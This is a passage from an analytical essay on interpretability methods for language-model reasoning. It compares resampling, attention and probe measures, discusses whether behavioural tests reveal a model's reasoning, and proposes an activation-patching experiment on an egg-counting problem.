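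Altering the activations gives better evidence than the probes alone that the model uses the graph, but it is not conclusive. The correct graph contains information about the solution that the model had failed to find, so the intervention may work as a hint rather than by strengthening a structure the model normally relies on. The paper also reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, which might be enough to move a model off a wrong line of reasoning. Steering towards a plausible but incorrect graph would help distinguish these explanations, because the model's conclusions should change to fit that graph if it uses the structure.

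### Where the measures disagree

If these methods measured the same kind of importance, they should rank the same steps highly. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, the rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for the attention measure and 0.20 for blocking attention, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation with blocking was positive in 19 of 20 chains, so the agreement is real. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations substantial, given the noise in resampling and the different aspects of causation the methods measure. But with a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, which is too little for either measure to replace the other when judging a particular sentence.

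JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to invented criminal cases in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme. A model had to choose between "guilty" and "innocent", and the main resampling experiment used 18 cases on which its verdict varied. The most important sentences generally recalled facts of the case rather than making plans or expressing doubt, perhaps because a verdict depends more on weighing evidence than on choosing a method.

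They found little overlap between the sentences that different measures ranked highly, and contrasted this with the "high correlations" of the original study. But the original correlations were only about 0.2, and the project's own correlation between attention and resampling was 0.23. They also judged the overlap by eye and used different models for different measures. The project adds little evidence of a conflict with the original study, but it shows that findings about which kinds of sentence matter may not carry over from mathematics.

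JeaniceK and colleagues also tracked the verdict by early answering. The verdict swung back and forth as the model worked through the evidence, and sometimes changed late in the chain. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that the answer to a hard question tends not to be available at the start. Activation probes predicted which verdict the model was leaning towards for up to 95% of sentences in new cases, but gave mixed to poor results on other kinds of judgement. A probe that works well on one task may have learned features specific to that task.

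### The case for relying on behaviour

A defender of behavioural tests can reply that many uses of these tests don't require knowing how the model computes its answers. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions from the same source is probably below 1%, because a model with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. This holds whether the model looks its answers up or calculates them. Someone choosing between two models can also compare how many reversed pairs each gets right, even if the developers don't release the weights.

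Activation probes show that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. For example, a model's activations may well encode that 21 is odd, although nothing in the egg problem depends on that. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its answers change, so behaviour is still the final measure. Behaviour alone may be enough for some questions. In Boppana and colleagues' study, forced answers led to much the same conclusions as the probe. The finding that models store the two directions of a fact separately also rests more on accuracy after a change in training than on activations.

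This reply is strongest when future questions resemble those in the test. The table and the calculator are equally reliable on problems with up to nine boxes, but only someone who knows how they work can predict that the table will fail at ten. Nobody can list all the ways a new question to a language model may differ from the tested ones.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular quantity by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose an activation probe finds where a model represents the number of eggs Ana bought. The researchers run the model on the problem with 4 boxes and again with 5, then copy that part of the activations from the second run into the first. If later computation uses the copied quantity, the answer should change from 21 to 27 (30 − 3), even though the text still says 4 boxes. If the answer stays at 21, the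 model either doesn't rely on that representation or has another copy of the quantity elsewhere.

The method needs two controls. Copying activations from a reworded problem with 4 boxes should leave the answer at 21, and a random change of the same size shouldn't produce 27 more often than other wrong answers. The method also has its own off-distribution problem, because the mixed activations may be unlike any that occur normally.

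To decide between the three views, researchers would need many models whose training they control. Some would train on reversed facts, inverted problems and incomplete texts, and others would not. The researchers would record each model's scores on the behavioural tests, exchange activations as described, and finally give every model a new kind of problem that none had met in training. The views predict different results:

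- If the tests expose the structure of reasoning, models with high scores should do well on the new problems whether or not they trained on the test formats, and their answers should follow the exchanged quantities.
- If the tests mostly expose training data, scores should depend on which formats a model trained on and say little about the new problems.
- If behaviour can't settle the matter, models with the same training formats and equal scores should sometimes respond differently to the exchange. The case for looking inside would be strongest if those differences also predicted which models failed on the new problems.

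Models might also respond differently to the exchange and still give the same answers to every new problem anyone tried. The internal differences would then matter for explaining how the models work, but not for predicting what they do.
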